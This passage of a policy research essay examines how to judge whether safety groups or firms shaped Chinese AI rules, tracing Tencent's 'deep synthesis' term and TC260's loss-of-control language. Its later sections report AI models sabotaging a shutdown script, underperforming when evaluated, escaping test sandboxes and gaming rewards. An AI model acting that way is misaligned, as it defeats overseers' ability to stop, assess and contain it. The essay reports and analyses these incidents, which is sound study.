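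This makes it hard for a group like Concordia to describe its standing in Beijing. American critics can call it an arm of the party-state if it says it shapes Chinese standards, but American companies have less reason to meet it if it says it has no influence. Western groups face a similar problem, because one that says a Chinese regulator takes its advice may have to explain what the regulator got in return.

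### Reasons to claim credit anyway

Money is the most obvious reason to claim credit. Donors will usually prefer a group that changed a regulation to one that held six workshops, and independent safety researchers in China have very little funding.

Foreign audiences also reward closeness to power. Kwan Yee Ng, who oversees Concordia's international work, said that American researchers particularly wanted to know whether China would consider slowing down if the United States did. People will value a group's answer to that question more if they think Chinese decision-makers listen to it. This gives the group a reason to overstate its position, which may be weak. SCSP judged that the people in China who work on the most severe AI risks appear to have far less institutional authority than the security and industrial bureaucracies.

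The natural compromise is to stay modest in public and make larger claims in donor reports and closed briefings. This protects the people involved, but it also removes the usual check on exaggeration. A peer who knows better can contradict ControlAI when it says publicly that it brought about a debate in the House of Lords. But if a group privately tells a donor in London that it got a clause into a TC260 standard, the drafter won't hear about it, and neither will the other groups that believe the clause was theirs. The people who could best refute the claim are the ones it might embarrass, so the group has a good reason not to tell them, which conveniently also protects the claim from challenge.

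A group can claim too much credit without lying, because it knows about its own meeting with the drafters but not about other groups' meetings. Three groups could each sincerely tell a different donor that they were responsible for the same clause.

### What silence shows

A group's silence is weak evidence about whether it has changed any regulations. Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of foreign-linked groups with influence claim it publicly, as do 2% of those without it. Then 95% of the influential groups and 98% of the others are silent, so the likelihood ratio is 0.97. Someone who had given a silent group a 10% chance of having influence should lower that to 9.7%.

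A group's silence about its influence is probably only weak evidence that it has any. Influential groups may be more likely to keep quiet, since a group with no contacts has nobody to protect. But even if 99% of influential groups and only 90% of the others kept quiet, silence would raise the chance that a group is influential from 10% to only about 11%. A group with no successes could also tell donors, "we can't talk about our biggest successes."

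Silence is stronger evidence against influence when an organization or person has little to lose by claiming credit. A Chinese law professor with no foreign ties can gain money and promotion from having advised leaders. If 60% of professors who had changed a rule advertised their role, and 20% of the others claimed one, then silence would be half as likely from a professor who had changed a rule as from one who had not. It would lower a 10% chance of influence to about 5%. An assessor should therefore treat silence as some evidence against the professor's influence, but as almost no evidence against the British foundation's.

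### Confidential disclosure

One possible solution is for a group to show its evidence to an independent assessor, who keeps the details private and gives donors only a judgement. The assessor could check whether a proposal predates the published draft, and whether the same idea appeared in earlier articles or foreign standards. If several groups used the same assessor, the assessor would also see when two of them claimed the same clause.

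Assessment would work better if groups submitted their proposals in advance. Suppose a group gives the assessor a sealed list of ten clauses in January, and three of them appear in a standard in December. Without the list, the group would tell donors about those three and leave out the other seven. With it, the assessor can count all ten and compare them with ten similar clauses that the group did not push for. If three of those also appeared, the group's record is not evidence of influence.

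The legal risk would remain, and could get worse for Chinese experts. Giving a foreign assessor an unpublished draft may be more dangerous than claiming credit in public, because a public claim need not reveal anything secret. An assessor should probably ask only for documents that the group wrote itself, which rules out some of the best evidence. Police who suspect a foreign group of violating the overseas NGO law can also copy documents kept in its office in China and question its contacts.

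The group's files also can't show why the official acted. To find out, someone would have to ask the official, who has the least to gain from answering.

Keeping the group anonymous would also be hard because the field is so small. If an assessor reported that an independent safety organization in Beijing had changed a clause on AI agents, most informed readers would guess Concordia. To protect the group's identity, the assessor would have to be vaguer, and donors would have to trust the word of someone whom they or the group had probably paid.

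## Can a term in a regulation be traced to the group that coined it?

Even if a group keeps quiet about its influence and officials don't credit it, anyone can search older documents for an unusual term that appears in a published regulation. The best documented case in Chinese AI policy is "deep synthesis" (深度合成), the CAC's name for AI-generated media in its 2022 regulation. The term very probably came from Tencent's in-house think tank, but it is much less clear that Tencent got what it wanted.

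### From "deepfake" to "deep synthesis"

The older term, "deepfake" (深度伪造, literally "deep forgery"), came from the United States. It began in late 2017 as the username of a Reddit user who put famous women's faces onto performers in pornographic films. Sheehan found that the first Chinese state media article to mention deepfakes, in August 2018, was about an American military project to detect fake videos. Chinese interest grew in February 2019, when a user called "Face Change Bro" swapped one actress for another in a clip from a 1994 television drama. That August, the face-swapping app Zao became the most downloaded app in Apple's Chinese store within days. The CAC and two other agencies issued their first rules on such videos in November, probably in response to the outcry over Zao.

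Tencent had reason to worry about regulation of AI-generated media, because it owns streaming platforms, a film studio and successful online games, all of which could use AI-generated images and voices. In May 2020, Tencent Research Institute published a report that called "deepfake" an "amateur and unscientific" name for such media and proposed "deep synthesis" instead. The report acknowledged the risks of fraud and election interference, but advised governments not to rush into regulation.

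Tencent continued the campaign that July. An article on Tencent Research Institute's website said that "AI deep synthesis" had entered China's Civil Code, although the code's provision on likeness rights uses the word "fabrication". Tencent also presented its first general white paper on AI at WAIC, in a speech that the institute published. In the white paper, Tencent urged regulators to "be prudent", according to MIT Technology Review's *The owner of WeChat thinks deepfakes could actually be good*. *Deepfakes for Good*, another summary, reports that Tencent saw great commercial potential even in realistic pictures of people who don't exist.

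Officials did not take up the new term at once:

| Date | Document | Term |
|---|---|---|
| November 2019 | Rules on online audio and video, from the CAC and two other agencies | deep learning, virtual reality and other new technologies |
| May 2020 | Tencent Research Institute's report | deep synthesis |
| December 2020 | Central Committee's list of matters needing rules | deepfakes |
| January 2022 | CAC's draft regulation | deep synthesis |
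| November 2022 | Final regulation | deep synthesis |

The word "deepfake" appears only in an article accompanying the 2022 regulation, not in the regulation itself. The article explains that the regulation responds to the Central Committee's call for rules on deepfakes.

### What the record establishes

The evidence that Tencent was the source is strong. Sheehan found no use of "deep synthesis" in Chinese state media before Tencent's report, and the term came into some use in policy debate over the following 18 months. Tencent also had a commercial motive and had publicly argued for the change. Most tellingly, the CAC chose "deep synthesis" even though the party's Central Committee had already named the problem. Keeping the party's term would have been the default, and Tencent's report would explain why the CAC dropped it.

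Nobody outside the process knows how the term reached the drafters. Sheehan suggests that Tencent's government relations staff may have pushed for it, or that it spread through policy debate until the drafters picked it up. Tencent may also have had a private channel to the CAC, because in January 2020 an AIIA committee working for the CAC had asked companies to describe their deepfake software and send in recommendations. One of the CAC's outside experts could have read the report, or another company could have used Tencent's term in its own lobbying. Advisers told Sheehan where the delivery-worker clause came from, but he reports no similar account of this term's origin.

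Sheehan describes the case with varying confidence. In his 2023 paper, he wrote that Tencent "managed to introduce and popularize" the term. In the summary of his 2024 paper, he writes that Chinese technology companies nudged regulators away from "deepfakes", but in the body he writes that how the term entered the drafting "remains a mystery". The body is more reliable, and quoting only the summary would make the case sound more settled than it is.

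The term is much stronger evidence that the name came from Tencent than that Tencent won lighter rules. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the CAC had a 30% chance of choosing this name if Tencent's term had reached the drafters and a 1% chance if it had not. The name would then be 30 times as likely if the term had reached them, which would raise a 50% chance that it had to about 97%. Suppose also that the CAC had a 50% chance of using the term if Tencent had won lighter rules and a 25% chance if it had not, since drafters can borrow a company's word without giving it lighter rules. The term would then be only twice as likely if Tencent had won lighter rules, which would raise a 20% chance that it had to 33%.

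### The word and the aim

Tencent wanted a neutral name because it wanted cautious regulation. It got the name, but the new term may have made the regulation broader. In the law firm Sidley's English translation (2022), Article 2 applies the regulation to anyone who uses "deep synthesis technology" to provide internet information services in mainland China, so the definition of that term determines who has to comply.

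Tencent's report may have helped bring more AI-generated media under regulation, although it was meant to make such media look respectable. Regulators had mostly been worried about face swaps. To show how useful the technology could be, the report described many other kinds of AI-generated media, and the CAC's definition was similarly broad. It covered text, images, audio, video and virtual scenes, including things nobody would call a deepfake, such as image enhancement. Providers had to watermark everything they generated or edited, review users' prompts and the results, and file with the algorithm registry.

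Sheehan offers this only as a possibility, because the regulators may have planned a broad rule anyway. The earlier rules give that view some support. TechNode's *China targets deepfake content with new regulation* (2019) reports that they already covered audio and video made with "deep learning, virtual reality or other new technologies". The 2022 definition, as the consultancy Asia Growth Partners summarizes it, also starts with deep learning and virtual reality, so the drafters seem to have reused wording six months older than Tencent's report. But the 2019 rules covered only audio and video, so their wording doesn't explain why the 2022 definition extends to text and still images. Tencent's report could be part of the explanation.

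The CAC also had its own reason to prefer "deep synthesis", a broad term that gave it more to regulate than "deepfakes" would have. It began as a regulator of online content and has steadily expanded its responsibilities. A regulator that wanted more authority could therefore favor the same term as a company that wanted less alarm.

The definition's breadth soon mattered, because OpenAI released ChatGPT five days after the CAC and its co-signatories signed the regulation on November 25, 2022. The definition included text, so the regulation already technically covered chatbots, which a rule about face swaps would not have done. This may not have hurt Tencent much, since the CAC wrote a separate regulation for generative AI within eight months.

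Tencent may still have benefited if a regulation on "deepfakes" would have been harsher. Sheehan describes the result as more far-reaching but perhaps "somewhat less severe". We can't know what the CAC would otherwise have written, but the closest available comparison is the 2019 rules, which banned the use of deep learning to spread fake news and required clear labels on false audio and video. The 2022 regulation also banned fake news and required clear labels on content that might mislead the public, and it added the watermarks, reviews and filings. By this comparison, Tencent did not get lighter obligations, though it might have avoided heavier ones.

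The word "deepfake" also remained in use. 深度伪造与国际政治的新图像时代 (Zhang Rui and Xiao Yi, 2025), an article in a Peking University journal, uses it throughout, but argues that only some deepfakes are meant to deceive and that others entertain or help people understand the real world. Tencent made a similar argument in 2020, but wanted to replace the word "deepfake". A search for "deep synthesis" could miss the article, even though it is closer to Tencent's view than the regulation is. The dangers also still receive official attention. In September 2026, a think tank of the state news agency Xinhua published an article on the risks of deepfakes, according to the English summary in the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Deepfake Risks Are Escalating, What Can Be Done?* (2026).

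### How to trace a term

The case suggests a procedure that would work for other terms:

1. Find the earliest use, and note where the search looked. Sheehan searched state media, so he showed that Tencent's report came before the term entered official discussion. An engineer might have used it in a technical paper in 2018. Tencent would then not have coined it, but could still have been the one to turn it into a policy term.

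2. Look for other sources within China, including the regulator's own documents. The CAC's rules on recommendation algorithms, signed a month before the deep synthesis draft, already banned the synthetic generation of fake news. "Synthesis" was therefore not a new idea to the CAC, even if "deep synthesis" was a new name.

3. Check whether the group and the regulator could both have taken the idea from abroad. By 2020 some English speakers already preferred "synthetic media" to "deepfakes", and Chinese experts followed the American debate closely. Tencent's report also described American and European bills on deepfakes. If the report and the regulation share a requirement that was in one of those bills, the drafters may have taken it from the bill. A feature that appears in the group's proposal and the regulation but in no foreign text is better evidence.

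4. Compare the definitions part by part. A single definition can have several sources, as this one probably did, and a group that supplied the title of a regulation may have had nothing to do with its scope.

5. Compare the draft with the final text, and read whatever the regulator published alongside them, such as the CAC's accompanying article. "Deep synthesis" was already in the January 2022 draft, so it did not come from the public comments. The switch most likely happened in the 13 months after the Central Committee's document.

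Tracing a term has to be done in Chinese. HKU's *deepfake 深度偽造*, a glossary entry for interpreters, quotes two Hong Kong news reports from December 2022. The Chinese one says that the party had asked for rules on deepfakes and that the new regulation covers the wider category of deep synthesis. The English one is headlined "China's rules for 'deepfakes' to take effect from Jan. 10". Someone who read only the English report would not have known that the term had changed.

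### Which terms are worth tracing

A term is worth tracing if it was rare before the group used it and the drafters had an obvious alternative. "Deep synthesis" meets both conditions, but it is weaker evidence than a term that would be harder to invent independently. It keeps the "deep" of "deepfake" and replaces the word for "forgery" with an ordinary word for combining things, so an official looking for a more neutral name might have thought of it unaided.

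Some terms are distinctive enough to date but not to trace to an author. Sheehan also traced "algorithmic recommendation" (算法推荐). From 2014 to 2016 it appeared in state media only once every couple of months, usually in passing. The number of articles rose from late 2016, with the attacks on Toutiao. The increase is good evidence of what had started to worry the party. But the phrase just describes what the software does, so any journalist could have coined it.

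A common phrase is even harder to trace to a particular group when it has been translated. If a British group campaigned for "AI safety testing" and a Chinese standard then required 安全 tests, the wording might match only because a translator chose "safety". The Chinese word means both "safety" and "security", so the drafters may have been thinking of hackers or banned political content.

A common phrase is weak evidence of influence, even if it has been translated accurately. "Risk assessment" might appear in 70% of the standards that a group had influenced and in 60% of the others, so finding it in a standard would multiply the odds of influence by less than 1.2. "Loss of control" has the same problem, because it is an ordinary expression in Chinese as well as a technical term in AI safety. An unusual list of requirements, copied in the same order, would be much better evidence than either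 phrase.

### What computers can add

Luo, Wang and Yang (2025), in *Laboratories of Autocracy*, traced policy keywords through about 3.7 million Chinese policy documents and government reports on all subjects. They took the keywords from the annual reports in which city-level governments list the policies they have carried out. Research assistants and then an AI model, GPT-4o, removed keywords too vague to identify a policy, such as "Promoting Environmental Protection", but kept specific ones such as "river chief scheme", which makes government leaders responsible for managing waterways. A program then searched all the documents for exact matches to the remaining 115,679 keywords, and the researchers treated the earliest match as the policy's origin. By this measure, 82% of the policies began with local governments.

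This works well for names that officials invented, but it would misidentify the origin of "deep synthesis". The collection contains only government documents, so the earliest match would be an official text and Tencent would not appear. An exact search also treats a renamed policy as a new one. Luo and colleagues partly allowed for this by merging keywords that nearly always appear in the same documents, which affected about 7% of the keywords. But when a new name replaces an old one, as happened here, the two will seldom appear together.

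Their main findings held up under this and two other ways of defining a policy. That is reassuring about national trends, but it doesn't show how often the earliest match is the wrong origin for a particular term.

They found that when a local government adopted a central policy under the same keyword, the similarity between the two texts averaged only 0.141, on a scale from 0 (completely different) to 1 (identical). Some of the difference is local detail, but a shared keyword is evidently a poor guide to the rest of the text. They also found that a local policy spread 41.6% more slowly after the leader of the city that started it left office. A term may therefore owe its success to an official whose career benefited from it, so an assessor should look for that official as well as the group that coined it.

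Software that measures similarity between passages is poor at identifying what the similarity means. *Beyond Similarity* (2026), a study of classical Chinese histories, follows a sentence from the *Analects* of Confucius through three centuries of official writing. One historian quoted it faithfully, another invoked it for its authority, and by the 260s it was a stock formula in documents about the transfer of power. A program can detect that all three passages resemble the original but can't distinguish these uses. Similarity was also a poor way to narrow the search. The better of two standard filters could discard only 2.5% of the possible comparisons without losing any borrowing that human readers had confirmed. Modern policy documents are a different kind of text, but they also contain many stock formulas.

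Chang, Ang and Sun (2026), in *Dual-Axis Policy Entailment*, tried to measure changes in Chinese policy directly. Experts labeled 1,000 pairs of directives according to whether the later one continued, broadened, narrowed or reversed the earlier one, or dealt with something else. On a sample of 119 pairs, two experts chose the same label 76% of the time. Their kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.53. The automated methods had these results when compared with the experts' labels for all the pairs:

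| Method | Kappa | Same label as the experts |
|---|---|---|
| Text similarity alone | 0.09 | 35% |
| Best language model without special training | 0.34 | 48% |
| Smaller model trained on the experts' labels | 0.52 | 63% |

The models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better. But the labels are also in doubt. The experts who first labeled the pairs treated two directives as related unless their subjects were clearly different. The two experts in the agreement test used a stricter rule, and each agreed with the original labels on whether a pair was related only about 43–45% of the time. The trained model's kappa is almost the same as the two experts', but the model may have partly learned the first labelers' habits.

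The experts had most trouble judging whether a later rule is broader or narrower than an earlier one, which is the judgement that matters for a case like Tencent's. In 20 pairs, both experts thought the later directive continued, broadened or narrowed the earlier one, but they agreed on which of the three it did in only 7.

Chang and colleagues also applied their trained model to directives on AI. For the years under Xi, it labeled 1,147 cases in which a later directive broadened an earlier one, 86 in which it narrowed one, and 18 in which it reversed one. "Broadened" can mean more money, wider coverage or stricter obligations. A company would welcome more money and probably fight stricter obligations, so even a correct label would not show whose aims a directive served.

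## Did AI safety groups bring loss of control into Chinese policy documents?

"Loss of control" (失控) is the idea that many AI safety groups most want officials to take up, but the groups probably did not introduce it, because scientists who advise the government were writing about it by 2021. TC260 has discussed it in more detail every year since 2024. The groups may have helped with those details, and in one passage from 2026 the drafters very probably used a particular group's experiment. Tencent's term was new, so the date of its first appearance was useful evidence, but "loss of control" is much harder to trace because it is an ordinary phrase for an old idea.

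### The official language since 2021

Most of the dates in this timeline come from *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (Sheehan, 2024) and The Straits Times' 2026 article *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*.

| Date | Document or speech | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| September 2021 | Ethical norms from the science ministry's expert committee | AI should always be "under human control" |
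| October 2023 | Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative | The same phrase |
| July 2024 | Decision of the party's Third Plenum | A supervision system for AI 安全 |
| September 2024 | TC260's Framework 1.0 | AI might try to "seize control from humans" |
| April 2025 | Politburo study session on AI | AI should be "safe, reliable and controllable" (安全、可靠、可控) |
| September 2025 | TC260's Framework 2.0 | "Preventing loss of control" (防范失控) becomes a principle |
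| May 2026 | Guidelines on AI agents from the CAC and other agencies | "Operational loss of control" is a security risk |
| July 2026 | Xi's speech at WAIC | AI should "always remain under human control" |
| September 2026 | TC260's Framework 3.0 | AI shows signs of recursive self-improvement (自我递归提升) |

The entries differ more than their similar wording suggests. 安全 means both "safety" and "security", and 可控 ("controllable") is just as ambiguous. Party leaders had used the slogan "safe, reliable and controllable" for years, and Sheehan concluded from the context that they mostly meant national security and China's own control over the technology. A country could make its AI more controllable in that sense by producing its own chips, even if its models did not follow their operators' instructions.

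The phrase "under human control" also doesn't reliably show what officials were worried about. In the Chinese text of the 2021 norms, which Sheehan calls the first hint that concerns about advanced AI were entering policy discussion, the phrase ends a sentence about people's right to decline AI services and to stop an AI system at any time. The committee may have been thinking more about consumers than about rogue AI. TC260 repeated the phrase word for word in 2026 (确保人工智能始终处于人类控制之下), but in a passage about misbehaving AI agents.

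The decision from the Third Plenum, a meeting at which party leaders set economic and social policy for about five years, is harder to interpret. It mentions the supervision system only in passing. Because the mention appears near food and drug safety and biosecurity, while AI-generated content comes up in a separate section, Sheehan inferred that the party meant large-scale threats to public safety. The official commentary was less clear. One explainer mentioned jobs, privacy and international relations, and only a later *People's Daily* article specifically raised the safety of large models.

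### Three versions of the TC260 framework

TC260's framework is the best place to follow how loss of control has been treated, because the committee has revised it every September. The *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) lists loss of control last among the risks, under "ethical risks". Its single sentence on the subject suggests that a future AI might acquire resources, copy itself, become self-aware, seek power and try to take control from humans. A table at the end matches each risk with countermeasures. The only one for loss of control is that AI systems in government and other key sectors should have emergency controls, which would do little about a dangerous model at the company developing it.

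Version 2.0 went further, as Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, and Jiang (2025), in *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*, describe:

| Subject | Framework 1.0 (2024) | Framework 2.0 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | One sentence about a possible future | A governing principle, a warning about sudden "leaps" in intelligence, and "circuit breakers" for extreme situations |
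| Misuse for weapons | AI could help non-experts make nuclear, biological and chemical weapons | Explains how: models learn weapons knowledge in training, and retrieval tools could help extremists find more |
| Open-source models | Flaws can spread from a base model to models built on it; TC260 favors open-source release | Criminals could more easily train "malicious models"; TC260 wants better assessment of how flaws spread |

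Sheehan and Singer read version 2.0 as a sign of growing concern about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models, though they found its measures on open-source models unsatisfying. They think it was written mainly for a domestic audience. TC260 published an official English translation, but released the framework at China's annual cybersecurity week rather than at the United Nations a week later. The framework is not binding, but they expect parts of it to become binding standards fairly quickly.

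On misuse, version 2.0 added less than their article might suggest. The article quotes version 2.0's advice to keep data about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons out of training, but TC260 had given the same advice in version 1.0. Other summaries attribute new material to the earlier version. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* lists a category of "derivative" risks under version 1.0, including the electricity used by data centers, but that category first appeared in 2.0. Anyone who wants to show that a group's paper came before an official text should date the text from the original rather than from a summary.

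The largest change came in TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), which treats loss of control as a present problem as well as a future one. Its list of flaws in models themselves now includes taking permissions and resources without authorization, deceiving evaluators, hiding abilities and refusing instructions. Version 1.0 called for timely action on threats to national security, the public interest and individual rights, and Version 3.0 adds threats to "human survival and development" (人类生存发展). Version 3.0 also calls for research on shared norms for catastrophic risks (灾难性风险) and has a nine-page appendix on managing the risks of agents.

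Counting how often TC260 uses the phrase "loss of control" would exaggerate the trend, because only some uses concern an AI that escapes human control. The phrase also covers ordinary systems that fail after an attack in version 1.0, weapons knowledge reaching the wrong people in 2.0, and a malfunctioning robot in a group of robots in 3.0.

The official announcements give little information about who contributed. The English text of version 1.0 names no contributors. For 2.0, the CAC's announcement names the national cybersecurity emergency team as the organizer but not the institutes and companies that helped it. The document's acknowledgments list influential technical bodies close to the government, along with research labs, universities and companies. Sheehan and Singer name only Alibaba and Huawei. For 3.0, 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) names the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies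 and a technical center of the CAC. None of these announcements mentions an independent safety group, but one could easily be among the unnamed "professional institutions".

### What the safety groups had published

Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI jointly wrote the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* and released it in July 2025. It asks developers to set "red lines" that a model must not cross and "yellow lines" that give early warning, for dangers that include cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. The framework is the most obvious way a safety group might have influenced TC260, since it covers the same risks and a state-backed laboratory co-wrote it.

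It cannot be the source of the original sentence, because TC260 had published that sentence ten months earlier. TC260 had also mentioned deception and self-replication in February 2024, in the document on generative AI that it later tried to turn into a national standard. If Concordia or the laboratory influenced those texts, they did so through earlier work or private advice.

The joint framework came out about two months before version 2.0, but that timing is almost no evidence either way about whether Concordia AI influenced the drafters. WAIC takes place every July and cybersecurity week every September, so anything a group launches at WAIC will come out about two months before TC260's next version, whether or not the drafters have read the group's work. The same thing happened in 2026, when Concordia AI launched its new risk monitoring platform at WAIC on July 19 and TC260 released version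 3.0 on September 14.

The contents don't match closely either. Both frameworks sort risks by severity, but TC260's sorts them by how intelligent a system is, what it is for and how widely people use it, while Concordia and the laboratory built theirs around red and yellow lines. These differences are only weak evidence against borrowing, because TC260 could have taken the general idea and kept its own structure.

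The sentence in version 1.0 is more specific, and any AI safety researcher would recognize most of the items it lists, because they have long been standard in the field. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the American computer scientist Steve Omohundro warned that an advanced AI might resist being turned off, copy itself onto other machines and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. Dozens of later works make the same argument, in Chinese as well as English. The list therefore shows that somebody involved in the drafting knew the literature, but not which part of it they knew.

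The inclusion of "self-aware" on the list is slight evidence against the influence of safety groups. Most researchers who worry about loss of control argue that an AI could be dangerous without being self-aware, and they often complain that talk of machine consciousness makes the subject sound like science fiction. A specialist would probably have left the term out. Perhaps an official added it to a specialist's list, or perhaps no specialist was involved.

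The best evidence of borrowing is in a box on "unexpected autonomous behavior" in version 3.0, which TC260 attributes only to "industry reports" (业界相关报道). It gives three examples:

- Some models refused to stop when told to shut down, and carried on by changing or disabling the shutdown script.
- Some models noticed that they were being evaluated, and then did deliberately worse or concealed what they had done.
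- Some models broke out of a test environment to improve their scores and attacked real systems outside it.

The first example very probably comes from Palisade Research, an American AI safety group. In 2025 it gave models a series of simple math problems and warned them that the computer would shut down partway through. In some runs, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged the shutdown script so that it could keep working. A drafter might have imagined a model that resists shutdown, but is unlikely to have made up the detail about the script. The second example resembles experiments by Apollo Research, a British group, though AI companies have reported similar behavior. The third fits an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face.

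If this is right, Palisade influenced a Chinese policy document without needing a Chinese partner, a registered office or a meeting with an official. The influence was small, because the example only illustrates a risk without requiring anyone to act. TC260 also had two other examples and would probably have included the box without Palisade's. A Chinese group could also have translated the result or brought it to the drafters' attention, but the text wouldn't show this.

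### Chinese scientists' own concern

The best rival explanation is that senior Chinese scientists were worried about loss of control and told officials so. In 2021, Gao Wen, a dean at Peking University, co-wrote a paper on the risks of artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches humans at most mental tasks. The paper described a system that repeatedly improves itself until it far surpasses people, and argued that without countermeasures the default result would be catastrophic. Gao sat on several high-level advisory bodies and, as of 2024, was the only scientist who had led a Politburo study session on AI, according to Sheehan. Andrew Yao of Tsinghua, perhaps China's most respected computer scientist, had been raising safety in public talks since about 2020. Senior academics often have more influence in policy discussions in China than in the United States, according to Sheehan.

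TC260's warnings about sudden leaps in intelligence, added in 2025, and recursive self-improvement, added in 2026, resemble what Gao's paper described, but they also resemble a lot of foreign writing. Sheehan notes that Gao's arguments were not especially novel, so the idea probably came from abroad even if Chinese scientists brought it to officials. The first of these warnings came four years after the paper, which also suggests that the paper alone was not enough to prompt them.

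The groups' influence is hard to separate from that of the scientists. Xue Lan chaired the committee behind the 2021 norms. In October 2023 he and Yao joined the foreign AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio in a paper warning of human extinction. In July 2026 Xue and Zhou Bowen both spoke at Concordia AI's safety forum at WAIC, where recursive self-improvement was one of the subjects. Zhou's laboratory co-wrote the 2025 framework, and he chairs TC260's working group on AI safety. If Xue persuaded an official, the credit might go to him, to his institute at Tsinghua or to the people who had kept him informed.

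I think the scientists deserve more credit than the safety groups for the early texts, because they wrote about the risk first and had direct access to leaders. For the later texts, the influence of the two is too mixed to credit them separately.

### Party doctrine

Version 3.0 does contain one list that TC260 almost certainly borrowed, but it came from Xi. At the Politburo session in April 2025, he called for systems of technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response (技术监测、风险预警、应急响应体系). TC260 put the same three items in the same order into its principle on preventing loss of control, which makes the wording traceable.

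Drafters in a party-state have strong reasons to repeat the leader's words, so the match shows where the wording came from but not why TC260 cares about the subject. It also raises the question of who influenced Xi. Zheng Nanning, an engineer at Xi'an Jiaotong University, gave the lecture at that session, so sending him a memo might have been a better way to influence TC260's text than attending a TC260 meeting.

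Doctrine also explains why the idea met so little resistance, since a party that wants control over everything important will readily agree that AI should not escape control. Sheehan and Singer similarly describe the risk as AI escaping human, "and therefore the party's", control. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* reports that Ding Xuexiang, one of China's top seven leaders, said in Davos in January 2025 that a driver can't accelerate with confidence if the brakes don't work. Safety groups may have benefited from a doctrine that already suited their message, but this makes their contribution harder to detect, because officials might have reached the same position without them.

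### Events and diplomacy

The AI incidents of 2026 explain a lot of version 3.0, though not the texts from 2024 and 2025, which came before them. ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* described how Anthropic's Mythos model, which had unusual hacking abilities, put AI safety back on the agenda between Washington and Beijing that spring. The attack on Hugging Face followed in July. In August, as The Straits Times reported, Moonshot's Kimi K3 bypassed the sandbox in which Britain's AI Security Institute was testing it. Because Kimi K3 is a Chinese model, the incident made it difficult to treat the problem as purely American.

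By mid-September, any competent drafter would have wanted to address agents that break out of test environments. So the safety groups had a better chance of influencing how TC260 described the problem and what it recommended than whether it raised the problem at all, and the shutdown script is a small example of that.

New developments in AI prompted Version 2.0, whose preface cites progress "beyond expectation" in reasoning models and the spread of powerful open-source models. These developments would have given TC260 good reason to expand its sections on misuse and open source even if nobody had lobbied for it.

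Beijing also had diplomatic reasons to discuss extreme risks. *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms* (Lim, 2026) argues that Beijing wants an equal role in setting international AI standards. A government with nothing to say about loss of control would look unqualified for that role. TC260 wrote in version 1.0 that it was putting Xi's global initiative into practice, which supports this view. But if foreign audiences were the main reason, I would expect official Chinese commentary to play the subject down. Instead, 2025 commentaries on version 2.0 by Wang Yingchun of Shanghai AI Laboratory and Hong Yanqing of the Beijing Institute of Technology both stressed the survival of humanity. The CAC published Wang's on its website.

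### Whether conduct followed

No binding Chinese rule seems to require developers to test whether a model could escape human control. TC260's frameworks are guidance. The revised Cybersecurity Law mentions AI but creates no new obligations for developers, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*. A week after releasing version 2.0 of its framework, TC260 published a guide to handling AI emergencies that does not explicitly address the most severe risks.

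The rules on agents come closest to addressing loss of control. In their May 2026 guidelines, the CAC and other agencies told developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behavior by agents, and said that users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. TC260 has also published a 90-page report on agents. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* found that the report mostly concerns near-term problems such as data leaks and unauthorized use of tools. The report also recommends limits on agents' autonomy and ways for people to intervene, which would help with loss of control. A developer could follow this advice for purely commercial reasons, since customers don't want agents that delete their files.

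In May 2026, Concordia AI reported that developers' safeguards against misuse were improving while safety from loss of control stagnated. In August it reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. These overall trends are discouraging, but they can't show how Chinese companies responded to Chinese documents, because Concordia tests foreign models as well as Chinese ones. Some of the August increase may also come from the new version of its monitoring platform or from more capable models. Testing whether TC260 had any effect would require comparing Chinese and foreign models of similar ability before and after each version of its framework. Even then, Chinese companies might have improved because their foreign customers wanted safer models.

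Some Chinese companies took steps on safety. In October 2026, Concordia AI's newsletters covered Moonshot's move to curb offensive hacking by its Kimi models, a new safety department at ByteDance, and DeepSeek's work to stop agents from gaming their training rewards. These steps followed alarming incidents over the summer and a new TC260 framework, and the incidents seem to me the more likely cause.

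### The skeptical reading

Skeptics think officials adopted the language of loss of control without sharing the worry behind it. According to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), Chinese policymakers largely see AI as powerful but governable. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged the risk of losing control of artificial general intelligence but ranked it a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term.

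TC260's own priorities fit this view. It put AI development first in version 1.0, and in version 3.0 it still calls innovation the "first priority" (第一要务). Three days after the release of 3.0, the state broadcaster 央广网 published an explainer, *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026). It quotes a CAC official who was concerned about polluted training data, backdoors in open-source components and gaps in compliance testing. The explainer doesn't mention loss of control, although preventing it is one of the framework's five principles.

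Sheehan and Singer agree that Beijing gives more weight to development than to risk, "in both rhetoric and practice", but they think the technical detail in version 2.0 may be a sign that the party is starting to take safety more seriously. The detail is some evidence of this, since a purely symbolic document would not need circuit breakers or a long appendix on agents. However, writing technical detail is the job of TC260's staff, and they would probably do it for any subject the CAC gave them.

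If the skeptics are right, the safety groups' record is less impressive even where they did influence the text. Officials could accept a sentence about AI seizing control because they gave up nothing by doing so. Getting such a sentence into a framework would show only that a group could succeed when nobody had a reason to oppose it. A mandatory standard that delayed the release of a profitable Chinese model would be a much better test, because the developer would fight it and the ministries that want growth would probably side with the developer.

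## What does an invitation, a committee seat or a drafting credit show?

If a safety group can't find its own words in a Chinese policy document, officials may still have given it access, such as a conference invitation, a committee seat or a place on the list of drafters at the front of a standard. Access is better evidence of influence when the host gives something up to grant it and when it brings the group close to the people writing a text.

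| Form of access | What the host gives up | How close it is to a text | What else could explain it |
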